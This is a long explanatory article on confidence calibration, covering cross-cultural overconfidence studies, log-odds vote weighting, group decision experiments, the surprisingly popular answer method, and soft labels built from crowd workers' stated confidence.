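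In another study, 60 students in Beijing and 54 in Michigan gave ranges for 20 quantities, such as the area of Australia or the temperature in a city a few days later. If the students had been well calibrated, the true value would have fallen outside their widest ranges only 2% of the time. For facts that already existed, it fell outside 59.8% of the Chinese students' ranges and 53.8% of the American students' ranges. For future quantities, it fell outside 53.2% and 41.4%. Both groups were very overconfident, and the difference between them was small by comparison.

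### What an observer would lose by discounting the Chinese answers

The Chinese participants were more overconfident than the Americans, but the two groups were right equally often, so giving the Chinese participants' answers less weight would be a mistake.

The observer might instead ignore the Chinese participants' confidence and treat all their answers as 68% likely to be right. Under the pooling rule that weights each answer by the logarithm of its odds, every answer would then get a weight of about 0.75. That is about half the correct weight for the answers they called certain, which should get about 1.6, and nearly four times the correct weight for the others, which should get only about 0.2.

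Recalibration works much better. The table below pools all the answers in each group and shows its effect.

| All answers pooled | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.0289 | 0.0141 |
| Resolution | 0.0205 | 0.0126 |
| Brier score | 0.2258 | 0.2204 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.1969 | 0.2063 |

The Chinese ratings are slightly worse than the American ones before correction and better after it. The corrected scores look a little better than they should for both groups, because the correction comes from the same answers it is applied to. Even subtracting the Chinese group's average overconfidence, about 15 percentage points, from each of its ratings would lower its Brier score to about 0.2045, but it would also turn a blind guess at 50% into an absurd 35%.

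Some Western researchers doubted that decision-making methods based on explicit probabilities could work in China. Yates and colleagues thought this premature, because their Chinese participants' confidence ratings distinguished well between right and wrong answers.

### Belief or use of the scale

The Chinese participants may not have felt any surer than the Americans. Someone who feels 80% sure might circle 100% out of habit, or because it seems proper to express certainty about an answer they chose. Psychologists call such tendencies response styles.

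The results for quantities count somewhat against this explanation, since a person who gives a range has no "100%" to circle. Wagers test it more directly. A person who says 100% but feels 80% sure should turn down a bet that makes money only if they are right more than 90% of the time. Yates, Lee and Bush (1997) used wagers in *General Knowledge Overconfidence* and concluded that response style alone could not explain the differences between countries.

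Wagers also measure belief imperfectly. People who enjoy gambling will accept bets that more cautious people refuse, and the taste for gambling may also differ between countries. In the blurred-image study by Li and colleagues, most people did not bet as someone with a clear probability in mind would.

If the difference is partly one of belief, it may come from styles of argument and schooling. Psychologists have proposed that students who mostly learn accepted answers get less practice at finding objections to their own views than students whose teachers expect them to argue both sides. This fits Koriat and colleagues' finding that overconfidence shrank when people wrote down reasons against their answers. The proposal could explain the Japanese results only if Japanese students argue more like American students. Yates and colleagues suggested another explanation, that Chinese society might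 reward people more for knowing the answer than for stating the right level of confidence in it. Both ideas are hard to test because countries differ in many other ways.

Whether people believe their ratings makes no difference to recalibration on the same quiz, because an answer marked 100% is right 83% of the time either way. It matters a great deal when the correction is applied to confidence expressed in another form. A habit of circling 100% might disappear when people rate their confidence in words or place bets, and a correction learned from the percentages would then make calibration worse.

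### Groups that find the questions harder

To compare more similar people, Burns and Luo tested 774 first-year psychology students at the University of Sydney. English was the first language of 445 of them, and Chinese, Japanese or Korean was the first language of 144. Each student answered 16 general-knowledge questions, half with two possible answers and half with four.

| First language | Answers to choose from | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
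|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 76.2% | 71.9% | −0.04 |
| East Asian | 2 | 64.7% | 66.3% | 0.02 |
| English | 4 | 64.6% | 55.2% | −0.09 |
| East Asian | 4 | 52.0% | 50.2% | −0.02 |

At each level of confidence, the East Asian group was right less often than the English speakers, much as in the earlier studies. But the East Asian group was better calibrated, because the English speakers were underconfident. The two groups also spread their answers across the confidence scale in about the same way, which is evidence against black-and-white thinking.

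The hard–easy effect could explain most of the difference, which Burns and Luo attribute to culture or perhaps language. On the two-choice questions, the English speakers were right 11.5 percentage points more often than the East Asian group and 5.7 points more confident, a ratio of 0.49 points of confidence per point of accuracy. On the four-choice questions, the ratio was 0.40. It was 0.37 when Lichtenstein and Fischhoff moved the same untrained people from hard questions to easy ones. The East Asian group's results therefore look much like those of any group that found the quiz harder.

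Differences in accuracy may also explain why Westerners were more overconfident in some studies. *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* (Ackerman, Binah-Pollak and Lauterman, 2023) describes a study in which people from East Asian countries, including China, were less overconfident on a numerical task than people from Western countries. Its researchers thought that confidence was similar around the world and that the differences in overconfidence came mainly from success rates. Similarly, 15-year-olds from some European countries did worse than East Asian students on mathematics problems and were more overconfident. In another comparison, Taiwanese students had lower academic achievement than students from Israel, the Netherlands and the United States, and were more overconfident.

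In their own experiment, Ackerman and colleagues showed people silhouettes made from six of the seven pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle, and asked which piece was missing. The Chinese participants spent the most time and solved the most puzzles. The Western participants spent the least time, were the most overconfident and were the worst at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But the Chinese participants were undergraduates on prestigious programmes, whereas the Westerners came from an online pool open to any adult, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of nationality.

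The 1989 comparison of China and the United States is harder to explain this way, because the two groups did almost equally well on the same questions. It is the best evidence here that people in two countries can differ in overconfidence on a quiz for a reason other than accuracy.

### Western students who think more highly of themselves

Other researchers describe Westerners as the more confident group. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, report that students from the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students from Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. They argue that manners don't fully explain the difference, because a brain area involved in metacognition is more active in Westerners when they assess themselves. The brain activity is weak evidence, since more of it does not show that a person feels surer.

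The finding is consistent with the quiz results because it concerns how much confidence people express, not how well that confidence matches their accuracy. A student can have a low opinion of their own decisions in general and still be too sure that potatoes grow best in warm climates.

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, measured self-esteem and overplacement, a form of overconfidence. They tested 319 students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada, and divided the Canadians into those of European and East Asian descent. The Japanese students' self-esteem was 1.21 standard deviations below that of the European Canadians. But across all the students, self-esteem had almost no correlation (−0.01) with overplacement.

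To measure overplacement, the researchers had students predict their rank on a mathematics test and on an empathy test, in which they judged emotions from photographs of eyes. Students spread ten tokens over ten bands, from the bottom tenth to the top tenth. Some students received coins instead, each worth about one Canadian dollar, and knew they could keep any they placed in the correct band. The table shows the researchers' statistical model estimates of average overplacement before the empathy test.

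| Overplacement in percentile points | With tokens | With coins |
|---|---|---|
| European Canadians | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| East Asian Canadians | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| Hong Kong Chinese | 6.3 | 10.1 |
| Japanese | −2.5 | 8.9 |

The Japanese were the only group that did not overplace themselves with tokens, but with coins they overplaced themselves almost as much as the others. They may have been modest with tokens only out of politeness, and given their real opinion when money was involved.

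The details do not support this very well. The Japanese students with coins predicted a rank only 3.7 points higher than those with tokens, which could easily be chance. The other 7.7 points of the increase came from their lower actual ranks. The effect of money on Japanese students also did not differ reliably from its effect on European Canadians. *Why do young children overestimate their task performance?* compared Chinese and Dutch children aged four and five. A promised reward for accuracy lowered the Chinese children's overestimation on a motor task but not the Dutch children's.

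The choice of test mattered about as much as nationality. With tokens, European Canadians overplaced themselves by 13 points more than the Japanese before the empathy test, but by only about 4 points more before the mathematics test. Students probably know better how they rank in mathematics because they have been graded in it for years.

Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018), in *Overconfidence Across Cultures*, measured overestimation, overplacement and overprecision separately in the United States, Britain, India and China. Indian participants overestimated their performance more than the others did, but neither overplacement nor overprecision differed consistently between cultures. *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence*, a conference abstract by the same researchers from the same year, had reported almost the reverse, with greater overprecision in collectivistic cultures and no systematic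 difference in overestimation. Task difficulty had the same effects across cultures in both published studies, so it predicted overconfidence more reliably than nationality did.

### Beijing and London

Comparisons of discrimination have been more consistent, at least for China. *Isolating cultural contributions to metacognition* compared students in Beijing and London who were similar in income, demographics and general intelligence. The students made simple perceptual decisions, saw further evidence, and then rated their confidence. Both groups were equally accurate, but the Chinese students' confidence better separated right decisions from wrong ones, mainly because of how they used the further evidence after a mistake. The result held in a second experiment that replaced this evidence with advice from other people.

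This agrees with the 1989 result, in which Chinese participants showed better discrimination on a very different task. *Overconfidence in memory of brand information* (2001) also found a stronger relation between confidence and accuracy among Chinese participants than among Westerners, although the Chinese participants were not overconfident on this task.

This may not extend to the general population, since the participants in Beijing were students in both 1989 and the later study, apart from a few academics. It may not extend to neighbouring countries either. *Metacognition and mindreading in young children* found no difference in metacognition between Japanese and German four-year-olds.

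### Navigation in 46 countries

Most of these studies compare no more than a few hundred people. *Cultural determinants of the gap between self-estimated navigation ability and wayfinding performance* (Walkowiak, Coutrot and colleagues, 2023) used data from 383,187 participants in 46 countries. Participants played a mobile game in which they looked at a map and then steered a boat to a series of checkpoints. They also rated their own navigation ability as very good, good, bad or very bad.

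People who rated themselves higher navigated better on average, but self-ratings accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in performance, compared with about 12% for age and 4% for gender. Countries whose people rated themselves higher did not perform better. The correlation across countries was slightly negative (−0.20) but not statistically significant.

The results for age suggest a reason. Men in their sixties performed much worse than men in their twenties but rated themselves higher. Walkowiak and colleagues think people may compare themselves with others of their own age and gender. If people also compare themselves with their compatriots, someone with a score of 70 will say "good" in a country where the average is 60 and "bad" in one where it is 80. Ratings would then help to rank people within each country but not to compare people from different countries.

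People in Germanic and Near Eastern countries overrated themselves most, and people in Nordic countries underrated themselves most, so "Western" is not a very useful category. An older study of drivers found a similar contrast, as 93% of Americans but only 69% of Swedes thought they were more skilful than the median driver in the room.

Nobody can say how often a "good" navigator should succeed, so self-ratings cannot be compared directly with performance. The researchers instead rescaled both so that the lowest country scored 0 and the highest scored 1, then subtracted performance from self-ratings. A positive result means only that a country stands higher among the 46 on self-ratings than on performance. It does not show that Germans are overconfident in the sense of stating probabilities that are too high.

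People may pick up some of these standards from those around them. Cheng, Anderson and colleagues found that people who worked in pairs became more alike in how much they overrated their rank. The effect of seeing overconfident peers lasted for days and carried over to other tasks. Small differences between groups could persist this way even without a deeper cause.

### The same hedge in different languages

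Words such as "good" or "fairly sure" cause a further problem when people speak different languages. Heyes and colleagues point out that people who share their confidence have to agree on how the expressions rank in strength and on what they mean. People from the same cultural group usually agree that "certain" is stronger than "sure", but not on the exact probability each word expresses.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this with answers from AI language models in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. Linguists had already found that Japanese speakers routinely use weak expressions such as "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use strong ones more often. To see whether AI models differ in the same way across languages, the researchers had three models from 2024 answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and include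 an expression of confidence with each answer. Native or advanced speakers judged how strong the expressions were.

The models followed the human pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones. It used strong expressions in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. When it used strong expressions, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

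The researchers then tested how people interpret such expressions. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in each of their two languages, together with the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

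Japanese speakers relied on the AI more often in Japanese than in English at every level of expressed confidence, including when it hedged. If speakers hedge most of what they say, a hedge is poor evidence of doubt, and listeners have reason to ignore it. French speakers treated expressions of confidence about the same in French and English. German speakers relied on strong expressions somewhat less in German than in English.

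The same people answered in both languages, so differences in national character or in trust in AI cannot easily explain these results. But the researchers used only 30 expressions in each language, and the Japanese hedges may have been milder than the English ones. They also estimated how often people would rely on a wrong answer from GPT-4o that used a strong expression, and got 11.7% for Japanese and 7.5% for English. These estimates are rough because they combine the AI's errors on one set of questions with people's choices on another.

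An observer who translates "I think" literally from Japanese could therefore see doubt where the speaker meant none. Asking for percentages avoids translating such phrases, but Yates and colleagues warned that numbers might make misunderstandings between countries worse unless people also agree on how to use them. The participants in Beijing and Michigan all gave numerical probabilities, but an observer would still have had to check each group's answers to learn how often the group was right when it said "100%".

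## Groups that follow their most confident member

When people disagree on a question, a group can take a vote, but counting a blind guess as much as a nearly certain answer seems wasteful. Mathematicians have worked out how much each vote should count if people's confidence is accurate. Experiments show that following the more confident person often improves a group's answers, but worsens them on questions that mislead most people.

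### How much each vote should count

Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, equally likely before anyone speaks. Each judge has some probability *p* of being right, and the judges make their errors independently.

If X is true, a judge says X with probability *p*. If Y is true, the same judge says X with probability 1 − *p*. Hearing this judge say X therefore multiplies the odds of X by *p*/(1 − *p*), and hearing the judge say Y divides them by the same amount. Because the judges err independently, the effects of their votes multiply:

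```
odds of X =   product of p/(1 − p) for the judges who say X
            ÷ product of p/(1 − p) for the judges who say Y
```

The group should choose X if these odds are above 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and the side with the greater total wins. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman explored its consequences in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). One consequence is that a judge's weight depends only on that judge's own accuracy.

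Shapley and Grofman give the example of five judges, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best judges alone. Under the log-odds rule, the two best judges decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. This rule is right 92.7% of the time.

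The same rule works when a judge's confidence changes from one answer to the next. Suppose one judge is 95% sure of X and two others are each 70% sure of Y. The first vote has a weight of 2.94, and the other two have weights of 0.85 each, or 1.69 together. The rule picks X, which has about a 78% probability of being correct.

But if the first judge is right only 75% of the time when saying 95%, that vote should have a weight of only 1.10. Y then wins, with about a 64% probability of being correct. Y wins whenever the first judge's real accuracy is below about 84%. An error of this size would not be unusual, since quiz answers given at 90% confidence are typically right about 75% of the time.

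Overconfidence distorts a weighted vote most near the top of the scale. Moving from 95% to 99% adds 1.65 to a vote's weight, compared with 0.54 for moving from 70% to 80%. A judge who says 100% gets infinite weight and overrules any number of others. If such answers are right only 80% of the time, as in the quiz experiments by Fischhoff and colleagues, each deserves a weight of about 1.39, less than the combined weight of two judges who are accurately 70% sure.

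### Errors that judges share

The log-odds rule can fail even if every judge is perfectly calibrated, because judges may make the same mistakes. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, give the example of radiologists who all look at the same X-ray. Suppose 20% of X-rays are misleading and three radiologists always give the same reading. Each is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence. The rule would give their shared answer odds of 64 to 1, or a 98.5% chance of being right, but the actual chance is still 80%, because the second and third readings add no information. The rule would also overstate the chance of being right if several annotators followed the same misleading instruction.

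Shared errors can also change the decision. In the example of the three judges, suppose again that the first is right 75% of the time. If the two who favour Y got their answer from the same newspaper article, they should count as one judge who is 70% sure. X then becomes the more likely answer, with a probability of about 56%.

Agreement can even be a bad sign. Shapley and Grofman describe three judges, one of whom is sure to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If all three agree, they are all wrong. For more realistic cases, Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping judges whose errors are related, estimating each group's accuracy, and then weighting the groups. This requires knowing which judges belong together, which confidence ratings do not reveal.

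### When two heads are better than one

In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues tested how well pairs of people combine their confidence. Both members of a pair saw two brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person said which display it was in. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how sharply their choices changed as the difference in contrast grew.

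In the model that fitted the results best, each person conveys how strong an impression they had relative to the noise in their own perception. If the members' sensitivities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the model gives:

```
pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2
```

Two equally sensitive people gain about 41% in sensitivity by working together. But if one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the pair has a sensitivity of 0.92 and would do better to ignore its weaker member. The pair only matches its stronger member when the weaker one is about 41% as sensitive.

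In the first experiment, 15 pairs with fairly similar members outperformed their better member. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to people's displays on some trials. The 11 pairs still gained when both members had the same amount of noise, but not when only one had it. In most cases where one member was less than 40% as sensitive as the other, the pair did worse than its better member.

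Two more experiments showed that the benefit came from talking. Pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Pairs who could talk did better than their better member even when they never learned the right answers.

If judges were calibrated and made independent errors, the log-odds rule could never do worse than the best judge, because it would be at least as accurate as any alternative, including following that judge. The losses therefore mean that one of these assumptions did not hold for people's reports. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains that people communicate a single feeling of confidence that combines what they saw with how reliable their eyesight is. A partner cannot tell whether a strong feeling came from a clear difference in contrast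 or from noise.

Later work has also found the benefit for similar pairs. *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* tested 34 pairs of adolescents in two age groups. On average, the younger pairs were 1.13 times as sensitive as their better member, and the older pairs 1.25 times. For members this similar, the formula above predicts about 1.20 and 1.24.

Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, asked whether pairs need to interact or could just use the more confident member's answer each time. They used the same kind of visual task with 29 pairs of men. The rule outperformed the better member alone only if the weaker member was at least 60% as sensitive as the better one. When abilities differed more, pairs who interacted did better than the rule, partly because they tended to follow the partner whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong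 ones.

Bang and colleagues also tested a common correction that rescales everyone's confidence ratings to the same average and spread. This removes habits such as always sounding sure. It slightly helped pairs with similar abilities but hurt pairs with different abilities, presumably because the better member had good reason to be more confident.

With only two people, the log-odds rule always gives the more confident person's answer. In a group of three, two less confident members can outvote a more confident one, so Meyen and colleagues tested seven groups of three students. Each student saw a different sequence of red and blue disks and judged whether it came from a fair coin or a biased one. The students then discussed their answers and agreed on a joint decision.

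| Method | Decisions that matched the evidence |
|---|---|
| Real discussion | 76.2% |
| Log-odds rule applied to the students' own ratings | 76.2% |
| Simple majority of the students' votes | 66.7% |

This comparison may favour relying on confidence more than one using ordinary questions would. The students saw different sequences, so they did not share misleading evidence, and earlier research had found people well calibrated on this task. The researchers had also designed half of the trials so that one student with strong evidence should overrule two with weak evidence. Even so, the groups tended to weight their members more equally than the log-odds rule would, although seven groups are too few to be sure of this.

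### When the surer person is more likely to be wrong

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) showed that the benefit of following the more confident member depends on the questions. In the first study, 38 people did Bahrami and colleagues' visual task alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired people of similar accuracy and took the surer person's answer on each trial. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. The surest of three people was right 71.9% of the time. The same approach worked on questions about which of two European countries was larger or had more people.

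Koriat then looked at two tasks that included many misleading items. People judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes had the larger area. Koriat sorted the items by whether most people got them right.

| Whose answer counts | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surer member of the pair | 85.9% correct | 19.9% correct |
| More accurate member overall | 82.5% | 26.6% |
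| Less sure member of the pair | 79.3% | 31.9% |

On the misleading items, following the less confident person would have been best. The same pattern appeared with general-knowledge questions. In Koriat's examples, the more confident of two people who disagree is more likely to be right about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney.

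Following the more confident member instead of the more accurate one gained 3.4 percentage points on the ordinary items and lost 6.7 on the misleading ones. At those rates, it would give better results overall as long as fewer than about a third of the items were misleading. An observer usually cannot tell which items are misleading. When The Psychologist reported the results, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked whether anyone could learn to recognise such items in advance.

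In Koriat's explanation, people judge a question by sampling thoughts and impressions about it, and feel sure when most of these support the same answer. People in the same culture draw on much the same impressions, so the answer those impressions favour will be both the most popular and the most confidently given, whether or not it is true.

Suppose 70% of people's impressions of Australia's capital favour Sydney. Each person recalls three impressions at random, gives the answer most of them favour, and has confidence equal to the share of the three that support it. About 78% of people will then say Sydney, with an average confidence of 81%. The other 22% will say Canberra, with an average confidence of 71%. These figures don't depend on the true answer. If Sydney were the capital, the same people would give the same answers with the same confidence, and confidence would look like a good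 guide to the truth.

Choosing the more confident answer also works with two answers from the same person. When people judged the same lines and shapes twice, a week apart, this method raised accuracy on the ordinary items from 81.2% to 82.5%. It lowered accuracy on the misleading items from 25.0% to 24.1%, but that drop could be due to chance. The effects were smaller than with two people because a person's second answer was often the same as their first.

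The participants in these studies never met, so the results show what would happen if a group always followed its most confident member. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) explicitly assumes that the more confident members dominate group decisions, though real groups don't follow confidence so completely.

### Giving everyone an equal say

Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes a study in which Mahmoodi and colleagues tested 98 men, in pairs, in Denmark, Iran and China. Each pair did 256 trials of a visual task similar to Bahrami and colleagues'. When the two men disagreed, the researchers picked one of them at random to make the final decision.

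In these disagreements, the better member was right about 70% of the time. But he went with his partner's answer more than 40% of the time, and the weaker member went with the better one's answer only about half the time. Both acted as though their abilities were more equal than they were, which the researchers call equality bias. The bias persisted when the researchers showed the men how well each was doing, secretly made the task harder for the weaker one, or offered money for correct decisions.

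According to Medical Xpress, the better member should logically have followed his partner 30% of the time. This is true only if he could tell when his partner was right; otherwise, he should never have followed him. Choosing his partner's answer at random in 40% of disagreements would make the joint decision right only 54% of the time, compared with 70% if he always kept his own. The men's confidence ratings gave them some idea of when to switch, so the best rate was probably between zero and 30%, and the bias may be larger than it looks.

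The researchers found no significant differences between the three countries. This contrasts with the studies of quiz confidence, but it does not show that the bias is universal, since all the participants were men doing one kind of task. The reasons for the bias are also unclear, though people may want to share responsibility for mistakes or avoid excluding their partner. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that group members tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see.

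Equality bias may depend on how the group makes its decision. *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* (Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments in which pairs who first made private decisions gave the less reliable member too much credit, while pairs who negotiated from the start let the more reliable member dominate. The second group also coped better when the researchers secretly added noise to one person's display.

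### Confidence that spreads

People who talk to one another can also pick up each other's confidence. Cheng and colleagues asked 104 students to judge strangers' personalities from photographs and estimate their own rank at the task. The students then worked in pairs on similar photographs for 15 minutes and again estimated their rank on the first task. The correlation between partners in how much they overrated themselves rose from −0.12 to 0.32.

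In a second experiment, people guessed strangers' weights after seeing the answers of an invented partner who ranked at about the 25th percentile. When the partner claimed to be at about the 90th percentile, people overrated their own rank by 15 percentile points on average. When the partner claimed to be at about the 27th, people underrated it by 11. People who saw no partner were accurate on average. Everyone who saw the overconfident partner also saw the partner's real rank, so the claim raised their self-ratings even though they knew it was wrong.

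A third experiment showed that the effect can pass from one person to another. Researchers showed 255 new people the answers of real participants from the second experiment. Those whose partner had seen the boastful answers overrated themselves by 9 points, while those whose partner had seen the modest answers were accurate on average.

These experiments measured overplacement, and people might not pick up confidence in a single answer from others so easily. But Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The perceptual and social components of metacognition*, found that people bet more on their perceptual decisions when a partner agreed with them and less when the partner disagreed.

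People can reasonably feel surer after someone agrees with them, but an observer who then combines their ratings as if they were independent will be overconfident. Suppose two people are each 70% sure of the same answer for independent reasons. After talking, both should be about 84% sure. An observer who treats these as two independent ratings will calculate a probability of about 97%, because the same evidence is counted twice.

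An observer who plans to use the log-odds rule should therefore collect people's answers and confidence before they talk. Hertz and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because the pairs in their experiments had to make the joint decision themselves.

### Weighting by tested performance

If stated confidence is unreliable, an observer can test the judges first. Roger Cooke, a mathematician (not the astronomer W. Ernest Cooke), developed a well-known method for testing experts. The experts answer the questions of interest, along with test questions from their field whose answers the organiser already knows. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

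The organiser then calculates each expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions, and about two true values should fall outside each expert's ranges. If three fall outside the first expert's ranges, two below and one above, and the rest are split almost evenly above and below the middle estimates, the score is about 0.8. If ten fall outside the second expert's ranges, five below and five above, the score is about 0.0001.

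An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, but an expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Narrow ranges therefore help well-calibrated experts but can't make up for overconfidence, which makes this method almost the opposite of following the most confident person.

Like recalibration, Cooke's method works well only if the test is long enough and its questions are about as hard as the ones that matter.

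### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that needs no test questions. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The group then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Sasahara's seminar notes on the paper give the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is a big city. They expect almost everyone to agree with them. People who know the right answer expect to be in the minority, because they can see why others would make the mistake.

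Suppose 65% of people say yes and predict that 90% will say yes, while the other 35% say no and predict 75%. The average prediction is about 85% yes, but only 65% said yes, so "no" is more popular than expected and wins. Weighting by confidence would not have helped if both sides were equally sure.

Prelec and colleagues prove that their method gives the best answer under certain assumptions about how people vote, and that choosing the most popular or most confident answer can fail under the same assumptions. They tested the method on US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. According to MIT News, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. If all these comparisons cover the same questions, the confidence-weighted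 vote made about 4% more errors than the simple majority vote.

Because the method works on a single question, Prelec and colleagues suggest using it where there is no record of past accuracy, such as when a panel judges the merit of scientific or artistic work. But it requires the people who know the right answer to realise that others do not. If the 35% who know about Harrisburg thought most people knew it too, and so predicted that only 10% would say yes, the average prediction would fall to 62%. "Yes", at 65%, would then be the surprisingly popular answer, and the method would wrongly select it.

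## Crowd workers who report how sure they are of a label

AI developers train many models on labels from crowd workers, who might say what a photograph shows or whether a post opposes vaccination. Developers usually send each item to several workers and keep the most common answer, so a worker who hesitated between "truck" and "automobile" counts as much as one who was certain.

Most of the items that crowd workers label have a right answer, or at least a consensus, so researchers can test whether stated confidence helps. Using it has often improved the trained models a little. Correcting each worker's confidence without an answer key has worked less well.

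### From stated confidence to a soft label

A soft label gives a probability for each category instead of naming just one. Researchers can build a soft label from votes alone, without asking workers how confident they are. If 40 of 50 workers say "truck" and 10 say "automobile", the label is 80% truck and 20% automobile. But this method needs many workers and misses any doubt they share. If all 50 are 51% sure of "truck" and 49% sure of "automobile", they all vote "truck", and the label is 100% truck.

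In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 crowd workers to sort 1,000 images into ten categories and give probabilities for their answers. They chose mostly images that earlier workers had disagreed about. Each person named the most probable category and gave its probability, could do the same for a second category, and ticked any categories that were definitely wrong. If someone says 70% truck and 20% automobile and rules out six of the other eight categories, the remaining two get 5% each. The final soft label averages the answers of about six people.

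Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on the votes of about 51 workers per image. The loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the categories people chose, was 1.281 or 1.369 with the new labels and 1.293 or 1.325 with the votes, depending on the training method. These differences were within the margin of error.

The new method needed fewer people but more total time. Each person took about 32 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a plain vote, so six people spent about 192 seconds on an image, while 51 voters spent about 92. The method therefore makes most sense when annotators are scarce, as doctors are.

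The stated probabilities may not have helped much. When the researchers kept only the two categories each person had named and split the label evenly between them, the loss was 1.300. Using the stated probabilities lowered it to between 1.281 and 1.287. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that the probabilities help, but the margin of error, about 0.06, was larger than the improvement. Much of the benefit may come from learning which other category is plausible.

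Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, did not ask people to state their confidence as a percentage, because people are poorly calibrated when they do. They showed 480 people images of digits, some handwritten and some generated by a computer to be ambiguous. For each image, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Counting "unsure" as half a "yes" rather than a full one changed the accuracy of models trained on the answers by less than two percentage points in every comparison.

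Soft labels usually did better than majority labels from the same new workers, so their benefit did not seem to come only from new workers correcting mistakes in the old labels. Such corrections could have mattered, because the new majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the ambiguous ones. On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, the best of three models was right 73.7% of the time with soft labels and 69.8% with majority labels. The simplest model gained only about one percentage point.

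Developers who combine several workers' answers into one can weight each vote by the worker's confidence. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (2017) argues that this is pointless, because the best rule for combining answers ignores confidence. It adds that sorting confidence into a few levels introduces noise, which can worsen estimates of each worker's quality. But a rule can safely ignore confidence only if confidence adds no information about which answers are right beyond what the rule already uses. This would not be true of workers who are right more often when they are more confident.

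### Agreement with other annotators in place of the truth

Recalibration normally requires a record of right and wrong answers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, tried to do without one by treating the other annotators' labels as the truth. Their method has two steps:

```
Step 1:   q = c / (c + (K − 1)(1 − c))
Step 2:   r = A q / (A q + B (1 − q))
```

Here *c* is the annotator's stated confidence, *K* is the number of categories, and *r* is the corrected confidence. *A* is how often the annotator chooses a category when someone else has chosen it for the same item. *B* is how often the annotator chooses it when nobody else has. An annotator who usually agrees with others has a high *A* and a low *B*, which raises *r*.

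Suppose an annotator sorts tweets into four categories and is 90% sure that one is anti-vaccine. Step 1 lowers 90% to 75%. This annotator also chose "anti-vaccine" for 16 of the 20 tweets that someone else labeled anti-vaccine (*A* = 0.8), and for 8 of the 40 that nobody else labeled that way (*B* = 0.2). Step 2 then raises 75% to 92%. A colleague who is also 90% sure, but has an *A* of 0.5 and a *B* of 0.4, ends up at 79%.

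The rest of each annotator's probability goes to their second choice if they named one, and is otherwise split equally among the other categories. The tweet's soft label is the average of its annotators' probabilities. Wu and colleagues write that they measure agreement separately for each level of confidence, but their printed formulas don't include this separation.

Step 1 is hard to justify. It treats all categories as equally likely beforehand and combines this with the stated confidence. But someone who says "90% sure" has presumably already considered the alternatives. The more categories there are, the more the step lowers confidence. With ten categories, it turns a stated 60% into 14%.

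Wu and colleagues tested the method on 3,221 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, divided into four categories, and 1,480 articles debunking false claims about COVID-19, divided into ten. The table shows the trained models' macro-F1 scores, a measure of performance from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms and counts every category equally.

| Labels used for training | Vaccine tweets | Debunking articles |
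|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 69.0 |
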